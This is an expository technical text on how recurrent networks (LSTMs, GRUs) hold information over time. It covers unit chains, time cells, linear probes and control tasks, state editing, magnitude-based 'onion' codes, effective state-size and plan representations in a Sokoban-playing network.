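Long memory doesn't require a unit that holds its value over time, as the chain described by Russell and colleagues showed. Ten LSTM units in a row can form such a chain. Each has a forget gate of 0 and input and output gates of 1. The first unit receives a cue, X or Y, and each later unit computes its candidate value from the previous unit's hidden state, with a weight of 3.

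At step 1 the first unit's hidden state is 0.75 if the cue was X and −0.75 if it was Y. At step 2 this value moves to the second unit, and the first, which keeps nothing, returns to zero. The signal doesn't weaken, because $\tanh(\tanh(3 \times 0.75))$ is again 0.75. At step 10 the value is in the tenth unit, and the output layer gives the answer.

None of these units has any memory if judged by its forget gate, but the layer holds the cue at all ten steps. The table compares the chain with a layer in which unit 4 stores the cue throughout.

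| | Unit 4 stores the cue | Chain of ten units |
|---|---|---|
| Longest difference in any unit | 10 steps | 1 step |
| Units holding the cue at step 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Units holding it at some point | 1 | 10 |
| Remove unit 5 for the whole run | No effect | Cue lost |
| Set unit 4 to zero at step 7 only | Cue lost | No effect |
| Extend the delay to 15 steps | Cue still there | Cue gone after step 10 |
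| Present a new cue at every step | Unit 4 can keep one | Layer holds the last ten |

Removing units for whole runs in an ablation study would show that all ten units in the chain are essential, which might be taken as evidence of a distributed code, although only one unit holds the cue at any moment. The effect of removing a unit for a single step depends on which step it is. The last two rows also suggest that a chain is efficient for keeping a record of everything that has just happened, but wasteful for keeping one fact over a delay of unknown length.

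Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025), in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, built chains like this into an agent that had to find an invisible goal in a maze. Each of 16 visual features had its own chain of 71 units, and a signal moved one unit along at every step. In equations, the state of a chain follows

$$x_{t+1} = S x_t + J u_t$$

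where $u$ is the feature's current value, $J$ feeds it into the first eight units and $S$ shifts everything along by one. When each feature was active only about 2.5 per cent of the time, the agent with chains reached the goal in 86 per cent of episodes, against 56 per cent for an LSTM with as many trainable weights. With dense input the order reversed, and the LSTM led by 93 per cent to 71.

The researchers wired these chains by hand and kept them fixed, so the result shows when a chain is useful but doesn't show that training would produce one. Networks can also store information without an orderly chain of connections. In *Recurrent Network Models Of Sequence Generation And Memory* (2016), training changed only a chosen fraction of a network's random connections. Changing a small fraction was enough to produce sequences of activity like those recorded in parietal cortex, and these sequences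 could store whether a cue had indicated a left or right turn. Memory doesn't require units to become active one after another, either. *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks* analyses linear networks whose current state lets an observer recover a long series of past inputs. An orthogonal network rotates its state at each step, so an input can spread over many units without fading.

### Sequences in LSTM agents

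In neuroscience, "time cells" are neurons that each fire at a particular moment in an interval and together cover the whole interval. Units in trained LSTMs can behave similarly. Huang, Lin and Richards (2022), in *Time cell encoding is decoupled from time perception in deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents with 512 LSTM units to judge which of two stimuli lasted longer. The units' average activity peaked one after another throughout a stimulus, and a classifier using the whole layer identified the elapsed time with 99.56 per cent accuracy. The units also peaked in sequence during the delay between the stimuli, when the agent did not need to keep time.

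Plots of this kind can exaggerate a sequence, because sorting units by the time of their peak always produces a diagonal band, even if the peaks are broad. Huang and colleagues also scaled each unit to its own minimum and maximum, so a unit that barely changes looks as active as one that changes a lot. Their plot of the delay leaves out units that peak at the beginning or end of the delay, as units holding a slowly fading or growing memory would. A sequence may also track elapsed time without carrying any other information.

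A delay alone is enough to make units peak in sequence, but whether the sequence also carries a cue depends on whether the task requires remembering it. In one task, an LSTM agent sees a sample on the left or right, waits 40 steps, and earns a reward for choosing the opposite side. Classifiers trained separately for each step can read the sample's side from the sequence units throughout the delay. If either choice earns the reward, the units still peak in sequence, but the side gradually becomes unreadable from them.

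Even the version of the task that requires memory doesn't show that units pass the cue along in a chain. Of the agent's 512 units, 328 varied measurably during the delay. The average activity of 86 of these rose or fell throughout, and the remaining 242 counted as sequence units. That second group could include a unit that held the cue's side at a nearly constant level with slight fluctuations. The separate classifiers would succeed whether the cue stayed in the same units or moved between them, but difference traces for each unit would show which happened.

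### What favours a sequence

Orhan and Ma (2019), in *A diverse range of factors affect the nature of neural representations underlying short-term memory*, trained recurrent networks under many combinations of task and circuit. They found that sequential activity and nearly constant activity lie on one spectrum, and that both the task and the circuit affect where a network falls on it.

If the input doesn't signal when the answer is due, the network has to keep time itself. Units that all stay constant can't do this, because the same state and the same input always give the same output. The copy task has a signal and the corridor has a junction, so units that hold a value are enough. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, whose later version covers about 80,000 plain recurrent networks, includes a task without any signal, in which the network starts in a given state,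 stays silent for a set time and then responds. Networks that learned this task developed sequences of activity.

In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, when that task also required networks to fall silent for 30 milliseconds after responding, they were more likely to bridge the delay with a limit cycle (a closed loop of states) than with a slow region. Longer delays had the same effect, as did larger learning rates, which make each training update larger. One network switched from a slow region to a limit cycle partway through training. Both mechanisms produce the same kind of sequence during a trial, but afterwards a network with a limit cycle repeats the sequence, while one with a slow region settles at constant values.

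These networks had no gates, and most of the delays in the detailed examples lasted only 6 to 30 steps, so the findings may not carry over to LSTMs. De Geeter did find a cycle in an LSTM agent trained on a corridor of ten squares. In a much longer corridor, its hidden state eventually entered the same cycle whichever side the treasure was on, and the agent always turned the same way. De Geeter then pretrained LSTMs by showing them different cues followed by up to 5,000 identical inputs and rewarding differences between their final states. The pretraining often failed. In an agent where it worked, the hidden state settled at constant values that depended on the cue, and the agent found the treasure on either side in a corridor of 1,000 squares.

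## Decoding and editing the whole state

Tests of single units can miss a fact that a layer stores as a combination of many units. To look for such a code, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that receives every unit's value at one step and has to name the fact. The network's own weights stay fixed. The usual probe is linear, which means that it computes one weighted sum:

$$s = w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_N c_N + b$$

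For grammatical number, the probe might output "plural" if $s$ is positive and "singular" if it is negative. Training sets the weights and the bias $b$ using sequences with known answers, and the probe is then tested on other sequences. The probe can also use the hidden state $h$ instead of $c$. Reading one unit is the special case in which every weight but one is zero.

### How a hundred weak units make a strong code

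Suppose the average value of each of 100 units is 0.3 standard deviations higher after a plural subject than after a singular one, and the remaining variation is normally distributed and independent across units. The best cut-off for a single unit, halfway between the two averages, classifies 56 per cent of cases correctly. If the probe adds up all 100 units, the difference between the averages grows a hundredfold, but the noise grows only tenfold because independent errors partly cancel. The averages of the sum are therefore 3 standard deviations apart, and accuracy rises to 93 per cent.

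| Units in the sum | Separation (standard deviations) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 68% |
| 50 | 2.1 | 86% |
| 99 | 2.98 | 93% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 93% |

A coloured printout of any one of these units would look like noise, and switching one off would change almost nothing. Difference traces are better at detecting these units. In the earlier example with 400 pairs and a threshold of 0.2, a unit with a scaled difference of 0.3 would usually pass the threshold. But the traces alone wouldn't show that the layer's state is enough to identify the subject's number in 93 per cent of individual sentences.

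In a real layer the noise isn't independent, because the units share their inputs. If the noise in every pair of units is correlated at 0.1 and all 100 units rise for plural subjects, the probe's accuracy is only 68 per cent. If half of them rise and half fall, the probe can give the two halves opposite weights, which cancels the shared noise and raises accuracy to 94 per cent. The amount of information in a layer therefore depends on how its units vary together, which single-unit scores don't measure.

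Researchers can also study the whole state without choosing a fact to decode. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and Golub (2019) looked for fixed points, which are states that the network's update leaves unchanged, and used linear equations to approximate the network's behaviour near them. The trained networks used only a few dimensions of their state. The fixed points lay along a line, so a network could store a running total of sentiment as a position on that line. Moving along such a line can involve hundreds of units, each changing only a little.

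### Reading grammatical number and correcting it

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, applied probes to the same standard LSTM in which Lakretz and colleagues later found the two number units. They ran the network on 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb, and labelled its state at every word as singular or plural to match the main verb. They trained ten probes, five per layer, for the cell state, the hidden state and each of the three gates. They tested the probes separately on sentences where the network assigned a higher probability to the correct verb form and on sentences where it assigned a higher probability to the wrong one.

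| Probe accuracy, averaged over words | First layer, right verb | First layer, wrong verb | Second layer, right verb | Second layer, wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell state | 76% | 58% | 91% | 65% |
| Hidden state | 74% | 57% | 90% | 62% |
| Forget gate | 69% | 55% | 86% | 61% |
| Input gate | 68% | 56% | 86% | 60% |
| Output gate | 69% | 56% | 87% | 60% |

To test whether the network encoded the subject's number the same way throughout the sentence, Giulianelli and his co-authors trained a separate probe for each word position and tested it at all the others. The test sentences had an attractor, a noun of the opposite number, three words after the subject. A probe trained at the subject did poorly a few words later. Probes trained on the words in between worked well on one another's positions, and the one trained just after the attractor worked best overall. The researchers conclude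 that the network first represents number in a short-lived form and then in a more stable one. A probe trained at the subject can therefore fail later even if the network still holds the number. The change in form also fits the division between short-range and long-range units.

In sentences where the network later chose the wrong verb, the probes were less accurate even before the attractor appeared, at the subject and the next word. After the attractor, their accuracy fell below chance. Giulianelli and colleagues take this to mean that the state no longer contained the subject's number. But accuracy below chance suggests that the probes were reading the attractor's number instead. The probe of Lakretz and colleagues did the same, even though the two long-range units almost always held the correct number. This can happen if the probe's weighted sum also includes many units that track the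 latest noun's number and outweigh those two.

The researchers then used the probes to edit the state. They stopped the network just after the subject, compared each probe's answer with the correct one, and moved $c$ and $h$ in both layers a little way towards the correct answer. If the probe is a logistic regression that gives the plural a probability $p$, and $y$ is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, the edit to the cell state is

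$$c \leftarrow c + \eta\,(y - p)\,w$$

They set the step size $\eta$ to 0.5. The edit follows the probe's weights $w$ and is largest when the probe is confidently wrong. The network then processed the rest of the sentence as usual.

After the edit, accuracy on the test sentences of Gulordava and colleagues rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent. On nonsense versions, in which random words of the same type replaced the originals, it rose from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent. For "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the network gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests" before the edit and a clearly lower one after it.

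The first gain is less solid than the percentages make it look, because it amounts to only three more correct answers on the 41 original sentences (35 instead of 32). The nonsense versions provide better evidence, with 18 more correct answers out of 369, though each group of nine shares one sentence structure.

The timing of the edit makes it informative about memory. At least three words separated the subject from the verb, so the change had to survive the network's own updates before it could affect the choice. Probes also remained more accurate at later words, including probes that read the gates, which the researchers hadn't edited. This is good evidence that the network uses the direction found by the probe, but it doesn't show which units store the memory, because the edit changed all 1,300 units at once and a few of them may have produced most of the effect.

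### Snow and soil water in river forecasts

A river's flow depends on water that fell weeks or months earlier and has since been stored in the ground or as snow. Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, trained standard LSTMs with ten units to predict a day's flow from the previous 365 days of weather. They trained one network for a basin where 56 per cent of precipitation falls as snow, and another for a basin without snow. Neither network received data on snow cover or soil moisture.

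The researchers compared each unit's cell state with the water stores simulated by an established hydrological model. In both basins, several units had correlations above 0.5 with soil water, and in the snowy basin some also followed the amount of snow. Such a correlation is weak evidence by itself, because snow and temperature both follow the seasons, so a unit that follows temperature will also correlate with snow.

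Kratzert and his co-authors therefore asked which inputs drove the unit that best matched snow. They used integrated gradients, a method that starts from a neutral input, moves in small steps to the real one, and adds up the unit's sensitivity to each measurement along the way. Precipitation raised the unit's value and solar radiation lowered it, and both mattered only when the temperature was near or below freezing. A store of snow should behave this way, and a unit that followed only the calendar would not be expected to. The published analysis covers one unit over one year.

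The researchers applied the same method to the predicted flow to estimate how many days of past weather affected the prediction. In the snowy basin, the estimate was 10 to 20 days in summer and 140 to 150 days during the spring melt, which reaches back to the beginning of winter. In the basin without snow, it peaked at about 120 days. The exact figures depend on a threshold they chose by eye to exclude noise, but the results show a standard LSTM using information from more than 100 steps back on a real task.

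*Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology* (2020) likewise reports that a hidden feature of an ordinary LSTM followed simulated soil water. But it also considers the possibility that ordinary LSTMs don't capture such stores well enough and that hydrologists need new variants.

Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, moved from single units to the whole cell state. They trained one standard LSTM on 669 catchments in Great Britain and then fitted linear probes to all 64 cell states. The targets were snow depth and soil moisture at four depths, taken from a weather-driven reconstruction of past conditions. The median correlation between the probe's estimate and the target was 0.85 to 0.90 for the upper three soil layers and 0.77 for the deepest. For snow, in the 33 catchments with enough of it, the median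 was 0.84. (Lees and colleagues equate this with 84 per cent of the variance, but a correlation has to be squared, which gives 71 per cent.)

Two control experiments tested whether these results were specific to the place and the date. In the first, the researchers used the probe to estimate one catchment's soil moisture from the LSTM's state for another. In the second, they shifted the states by 180 days.

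| Soil layer | Matched state | State from another catchment | State shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The matched states did best at every depth, so the state contains information about the particular catchment and day. But most of the correlation remains when the catchment is changed, because British catchments share much of their weather. The appropriate baseline for a correlation of 0.90 is therefore 0.76 rather than zero.

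The snow result shows how a probe can miss information that an LSTM holds. When Lees and colleagues trained the snow probe on all 669 catchments, every weight went to zero, because most catchments have hardly any snow. When they trained it on the 33 snowy ones, the probe recovered the signal from the same LSTM. One of its two largest weights was on unit 48, which barely changed in summer.

The number of units with large weights depends partly on how the probe was trained, so it doesn't directly measure the size of the code. Lees and colleagues used a mixture of two penalties on the weights. One tends to choose a single unit from a group of similar ones, and the other shares the weight among them, so a different mixture could give a different count from the same network. The researchers expect information to be spread out because nothing in the LSTM's design confines it to one unit, and because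 dropout during training favors storing the same information in more than one place.

Later work has changed both the training and the architecture. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024) warn in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin* against small, uniform datasets like the one used to train the 2019 networks, so the snow unit may not be typical of better-trained models. De la Fuente writes in *Toward interpretable LSTM-based modeling of hydrological systems* that LSTMs have become one of the default methods in the field, but is concerned that they remain hard to interpret.

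One response is to design cell states that have a physical meaning. In PECAN, the model in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026), the cell states must conserve mass, so each represents an amount of stored water. Over time, these states rose and fell with satellite-based estimates of soil moisture, but the two differed in which parts of the watershed were wettest. Errors in the satellite product may explain part of the mismatch.

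### What a high probe score can hide

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may compute the answer itself from other information in the state. This may have happened in the soil-moisture study. The linear probe followed changes over time but missed each catchment's average wetness, whereas a small neural-network probe got much closer. Lees and colleagues conclude that the state contains the average in a non-linear form. But the LSTM also receives fixed facts about each catchment, such as soil type and terrain. A flexible probe could use traces of these to identify the catchment, then output the typical wetness it had learned for that catchment.

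In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this problem. They probed ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs that read in both directions, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They call the difference between the probe's accuracy on parts of speech and its accuracy on the control task selectivity.

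| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes appeared equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units did almost as well at memorising arbitrary tags. Its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real task is therefore little evidence that ELMo represented parts of speech. The control also reversed a comparison between layers. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), probably because word identity is easier to read from the first.

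*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags can only come from the probe. Its proposed method scored 74.48 per cent on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but a different test had suggested the opposite.

This objection matters when researchers use probes to study memory. Suppose they give each subject noun a random label and train a probe to recover that label from the network's state four words later. The probe must memorise the labels, but the state must also still identify the noun. A high score on this control would then show that the network retains more about the subject than its grammatical number.

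The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to a problem that also arises in studies of LSTMs. In the language models that the second paper studied, states from early in a chain of reasoning succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes outperformed it in all 50 cases, so they detected more than position. Researchers could apply the same kind of control at each time step to probes that decode an early event from an LSTM's state.

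A control task can't show that the network uses the information a probe reads. Suppose an event raises the state of one hidden unit by 0.5 and lowers another's by 0.5, and every other part of the network gives the two units equal weights. Their sum doesn't change, so the event doesn't affect anything the network does, but a probe that subtracts one unit from the other still reads the event perfectly.

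In practice, an LSTM's state may hold information that its output fails to use properly. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* used a bidirectional LSTM to supply missing suffixes in Basque sentences. Even when the LSTM chose a wrong suffix, probes could largely recover the grammatical information needed for the right one. However, the probes had two hidden layers, so they may have contributed some of the answer themselves.

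An intervention is a stronger test than a probe because it checks whether the network responds to the change. In the example with two cancelling units, moving the state along the direction that the probe reads would leave the output unchanged. But a large edit can push the state to values it never takes in normal use, and an edit made just before the answer may act on the output without involving memory. The best edits are small, come early, and produce the specific answer expected from the stored fact.

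### Order stored as size

Linear probes and edits along one direction assume that a network gives each fact its own direction in the state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found small networks that do not store facts this way. They used GRUs rather than LSTMs because a GRU has only one state to edit. Each GRU read up to nine symbols from a set of 30, then a signal to repeat the list. During recall, it received each of its outputs as the next input. Networks of 48 to 1,024 units all solved the task, repeating 95 to 100 per cent of lists without error.

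Csordás and his co-authors first guessed that each position in the list had its own set of directions in the state. To test this, they ran the network on two lists and copied the part of the state assigned to certain positions from one run into the other. If the guess was right, the network would then recite a list with exactly those symbols exchanged. They trained a rotation of the state and an assignment of its dimensions to positions, keeping the GRU's own weights fixed, so the directions didn't have to match single units. They next guessed that the network stored pairs of neighbouring symbols.

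Neither guess explained the smallest networks, so the researchers looked at the gates. In a GRU, the new state is

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,u_t$$

where $u$ is the candidate value and the gate $z$ sets how much of it replaces the old state. In a network of 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together as the list went on, so each new symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. This suggested a third possibility, in which a symbol has the same direction wherever it occurs and its size gives its position. The researchers call this an onion representation, because the network has to remove the outer layer before it can read the next. To edit it, they subtracted the old symbol's direction and added the new one's, both scaled to the target position.

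| Share of edits that gave the intended list | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Directions for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Size for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Csordás and colleagues say the 128-unit networks have separate directions for each position, but edits based on that idea worked only 1 per cent of the time in those networks. The linear account is well supported for pairs in networks with at least 256 units, and for single positions in networks with at least 512.

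Editing by magnitude worked in networks of every size, including those with a clear linear code, so its success doesn't prove that a network stores order only by magnitude. The claim that the smallest networks do so also depends on the linear edits having failed in them, which could have happened because the search for directions was too weak. The researchers checked this with 64-unit GRUs that didn't receive their own outputs during recall and so couldn't remove symbols from the state one at a time. Edits to pairs worked 95 per cent of the time in these networks, so the search can find a linear code in a network this small when there is one.

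### Why unit plots and linear probes miss it

A single unit is enough to show the problem. Suppose it stores three symbols, each X (+1) or Y (−1), at scales of 1, 0.4 and 0.16. The list X, Y, X gives

$$1 - 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76$$

The value is positive, so the first symbol is X. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, so the second is Y. Adding 0.4 gives 0.16, so the third is X. The network can decode the symbols the same way if it receives each answer as its next input.

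| List | XXX | XXY | XYX | XYY | YXX | YXY | YYX | YYY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1.56 | 1.24 | 0.76 | 0.44 | −0.44 | −0.76 | −1.24 | −1.56 |

The unit holds all three symbols exactly, but a linear probe on it can only split its values at a single cut-off. A cut-off at zero identifies the first symbol every time. The best cut-off for the second symbol is right for six of the eight lists. The best one for the third is right for only five, because the third symbol alternates between X and Y along the scale.

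Adding units doesn't help a linear probe if they all use the same three scales. If three units used different ratios between the scales, the probe could solve for each symbol. In the small GRUs the gates closed at nearly the same time, and a linear probe recovered the whole list from 64 units only 1 per cent of the time. A probe with a hidden layer did so 4 per cent of the time. A probe that decoded one symbol, subtracted it and went on to the next reached 97 per cent.

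A plot of the unit would be misleading in a different way, because the unit would seem to store the first symbol plus noise, when the apparent noise is the rest of the list. A difference trace does detect the later symbols, because it changes one symbol and holds the others constant. In this example, changing the first, second or third symbol shifts the unit by 1.84, 0.73 or 0.29 standard deviations, respectively. A fourth symbol at the next scale down would shift it by only about 0.12, which falls below the 0.2 threshold used earlier and would count as no response.

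The largest GRUs behaved differently. In a network of 1,024 units, the gates of individual units closed sharply at different points in the list, so separate groups of units each stored a different part of it. Recording single units would reveal much of this code. Since the task and training method were the same across networks, whether examining units one by one would work depended only on network size.

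Csordás and colleagues suspect that LSTMs can store order by size too, but they didn't test any. One partial precedent is a small LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues trained on nested sentences, in which a single unit held the grammatical number of earlier subjects as smaller differences within one value.

### Following information through the layer

Probes show what the whole state contains, but assigning that information to units takes a further step. Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, did this with information theory. They divide the units into two sets, $Y_R$ and $Y_0$, and calculate how much of the information shared by the input and the correct output is in $Y_R$ but not in $Y_0$. At first $Y_R$ contains every unit. The method then repeatedly moves one unit to $Y_0$, choosing the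 unit whose removal reduces this information the least. This ranks the units without testing every possible combination.

They trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and standard LSTMs, each with 12 units. In one task the networks had to store three yes-or-no facts that arrived at different times. In the other they were shown a moving block and later had to output its size, direction and brightness. The delay before the answer was one to five steps, and every network had to reach 98 per cent accuracy.

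In the LSTMs and GRUs, a fact settled within about three steps and stayed in the same units. In the plain networks, it kept moving from unit to unit when the delay was always the same length. When the delay varied during training, facts stayed in place much more, even in the plain networks. A code that stays the same from step to step is safer when the timing of the question is unpredictable.

The code stayed in place but wasn't sparse. Each fact was usually spread over several units, and many units carried more than one. To test the ranking, Hintze and colleagues set groups of units to zero. Removing the units ranked highest for one fact damaged that fact more than the other two.

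The method can undercount copies. If two units hold the same bit, moving either one into $Y_0$ leaves $Y_R$ with no unique information. The whole bit is then attributed to the first unit moved, and the second seems to contribute nothing. The networks were also tiny and the delays short, so the finding that information stays in the same units in LSTMs may not extend to hundreds of units and hundreds of steps.

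### How much of the state is in use

*Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues, 2025) measures how many independent numbers a network carries forward, whatever they represent. The measure applies to models whose outputs are weighted sums of their inputs, $y = Tu$, where the weights in $T$ may depend on the input. These include attention and many newer recurrent designs, but not standard LSTMs, whose state feeds back through non-linear functions.

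For any step $i$, the researchers take the part of $T$ that connects inputs before $i$ to outputs from $i$ onwards. This block contains all the influence of past inputs on those outputs. Its rank, the number of independent patterns it contains, is the effective state-size. If two units receive the same input and both keep 90 per cent of their value at each step, their values are always proportional, so the rank is 1. If one keeps only 50 per cent, the two can hold different combinations of recent inputs, and the rank is 2.

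In practice almost every pattern contributes a little, so the researchers use a graded version. They take the strengths of the patterns (the singular values), scale them to add up to 1, and compute

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_m p_m \ln p_m\Big)$$

Two equally strong patterns give 2, while strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.4.

Parnichkun and his co-authors tested the measure on a recall task in which a model reads a list of paired items and must later supply the partner of each one. Effective state-size, relative to the number of pairs, predicted accuracy much better than total state size did. The measure also distinguished two kinds of failure. In state saturation, the model uses nearly all of its state and needs a larger one. In state collapse, the state is large enough, but the model doesn't learn to use its capacity during training.

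In large language models, effective state-size dropped at the markers that separate texts, most strongly in models with attention and not at all in the simplest linear design. The LSTM that Chien and colleagues studied seemed to clear its memory in a similar way at the end of a sentence. Parnichkun and colleagues count independent dimensions without identifying which units provide them, so a small effective state-size could come from one unit or from a thousand that move together.

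### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

The most elaborate recent example of reading and editing a recurrent state comes from DRC(3,3), a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player has to push boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network's layers are convolutional LSTMs, a variant of the standard LSTM in which each channel is a grid of units laid over the board.

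In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), probes predicted, for every square, the direction in which a box would later leave it. Editing the state to change the probes' predictions also changed how the network moved the boxes, which is strong evidence that the network uses the plan stored in its state. In one level, the probes showed the network planning to push a box down and to the right, then switching to another plan. There was no sign that it held several plans at once and compared them.

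*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces the plan to individual channels. Many of them directly represent the tendency to move in a given direction, some in the short term and others in the long term, so the plan can be read with something simpler than a general probe. "Short term" and "long term" here describe how far ahead a move lies, so a long-term channel need not hold old information. The board also remains visible throughout the game, so the network could rebuild its plan at any step, whereas an LSTM that has to remember whether the first symbol was X or Y cannot see that symbol again.
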